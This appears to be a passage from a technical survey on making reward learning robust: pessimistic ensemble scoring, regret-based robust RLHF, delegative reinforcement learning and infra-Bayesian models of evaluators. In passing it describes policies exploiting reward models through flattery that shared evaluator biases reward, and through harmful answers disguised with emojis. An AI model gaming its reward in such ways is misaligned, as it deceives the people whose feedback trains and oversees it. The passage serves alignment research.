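$$\tilde r = -\tau \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big] \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}.$$

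Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the possible rewards for an answer, and $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The approximation is exact if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution. With $\tau = 1$, a familiar answer with mean 2 and variance 0.1 gets an adjusted score of 1.95. A strange answer with mean 3 and variance 4 gets only 1, so the familiar one ranks higher. When $\tau$ is very large, the formula averages the models' scores, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, it gives the lowest score.

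Hahami and colleagues stress that the adjustment depends on an accurate estimate of uncertainty. With five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. Models may also share an error. If evaluators give flattery an extra point, every model that learns from their comparisons will tend to do the same. Because the models agree, the variance is small and the system subtracts almost nothing. Training each model on a different group of evaluators would help only if the groups had different biases.

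*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes unusual answers when choosing the best of several. This works if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for those that exploit the reward. It could catch a harmful answer written with emojis in place of spaces, but it would probably miss ordinary flattery, which isn't unusual.

Robust training considers every reward function within some distance of the learned one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two versions. The standard version maximizes the policy's worst-case reward across these functions, while the paper's version minimizes its worst-case regret.

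Suppose two answers have learned scores of 3 and 2, and the errors in the two scores add up to at most 4. The standard version gives each answer half the time, even though one scored higher, because the worst case always lowers the score of whichever answer the policy gives more often. The regret version gives the higher-scoring answer 62.5% of the time. It can lose at most 1.875 compared with the better answer, while an even split can lose 2.5.

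Wang and colleagues tested the methods on a language model with half a billion parameters. One reward model guided training, and a second, which stood in for the true reward, scored the results. The table shows each method's largest improvement in the second model's scores.

| Training method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Robust training on regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard method | 1.27 |
| PPO, another standard method | 1.20 |
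| Several reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Several reward models, averaged | 0.94 |
| Robust training on worst-case reward | 0.79 |

The regret version did best, but the other cautious methods in the table did worse than ordinary training, so pessimism can do more harm than good. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to set the initial size of the allowed error and to tune the training. Developers couldn't do this for errors their evaluators share unless they had a better source of judgment than those evaluators.

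The guarantee holds only if the true reward is among the possibilities the system considers. Allowing for larger errors makes this more likely, but it also makes the policy spread its answers more evenly. As the allowed error grows without limit, the regret version approaches a policy that gives every possible answer equally often, which would be useless for a chatbot. To protect against a serious shared error without making the whole system useless, developers need some idea of where the error is.

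### Delegating risky actions

A learner may need to assume less about people if it relies on them mainly to avoid irreversible mistakes. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a trap if entering it permanently lowers the reward an agent can earn. Suppose one of two buttons gives a steady reward and the other ends all future reward. An agent that doesn't know which is which can't safely find out by trying them.

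In Kosoy's method, the agent either acts itself or lets a human adviser act at each step. It keeps a list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. The agent takes an action itself only if every hypothesis still on its list gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. Otherwise it delegates and learns from what the adviser does.

Kosoy requires two things of the adviser in every state:

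- The adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- The adviser takes an action that is best in the long run with a probability above some fixed number $\epsilon$.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the adviser could make poor choices almost 99% of the time, as long as none was irreversible. In this respect, Kosoy's assumptions are much weaker than Boltzmann rationality. But an adviser who fitted the Boltzmann formula exactly would sometimes enter a trap, which would violate Kosoy's other condition.

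Kosoy proved that the agent's average regret approaches zero as the agent plans further ahead. If it plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on regret falls to about a tenth of its previous value, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold, so the adviser has to step in for a shrinking share of decisions.

The proof covers a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must describe the adviser's behaviour correctly. All the hypotheses share the same fixed reward function, so the agent learns how the world works and how to stay safe, but not what the adviser wants. The condition on traps is least realistic for a very capable AI, because people may be unable to recognize a trap in a plan they don't understand.

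### Describing people only in part

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis about a person has to give an exact probability for everything the person might do. In Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory, a hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions. For example, the set might include every distribution in which an evaluator, Priya, marks down obvious factual errors at least 90% of the time, with the rest of her behaviour left open. The real Priya can fit this description however complicated she is.

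*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), by Kosoy, explains the approach with two urns. Half the balls in one urn are red, and nobody knows the proportion in the other. A bet that pays 100 on red is worth 50 with the first urn. If the second urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70% red, the same bet is worth 30 in the worst case. An infra-Bayesian agent picks the option with the best worst case, so it prefers the first urn. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour would value both bets at 50.

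Because a hypothesis no longer predicts everything, regret needs a new definition. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), regret measures how much worse the learner does than someone who knows which hypothesis is true but doesn't know what will happen within the range it allows. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives examples of hypotheses that recommend one action in each situation and set a minimum for its results, but predict nothing about the other actions.

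This approach directly answers the complaint that the learner's hypotheses never include the true person. Theorists have proved regret bounds for such learners in several abstract settings, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working version for finite problems. These results are still far from a system that learns what a real person wants. Somebody has to choose partial descriptions that are true of people and specific enough to be useful, because a description that allows Priya to do anything would be true but would guarantee nothing.

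These theories also assume that the learner can observe its reward, which a value learner can't do. A partial description may be correct that Priya prefers flattering answers at least 60% of the time, but we can't tell from this whether flattery is good for her. Designers could leave that open too, for example by allowing flattery to be worth anything from −1 to 1. A system that prepared for the worst case would then flatter Priya only if doing so brought enough other benefits. But the designers would first have to suspect that her approval of flattery might be a mistake.
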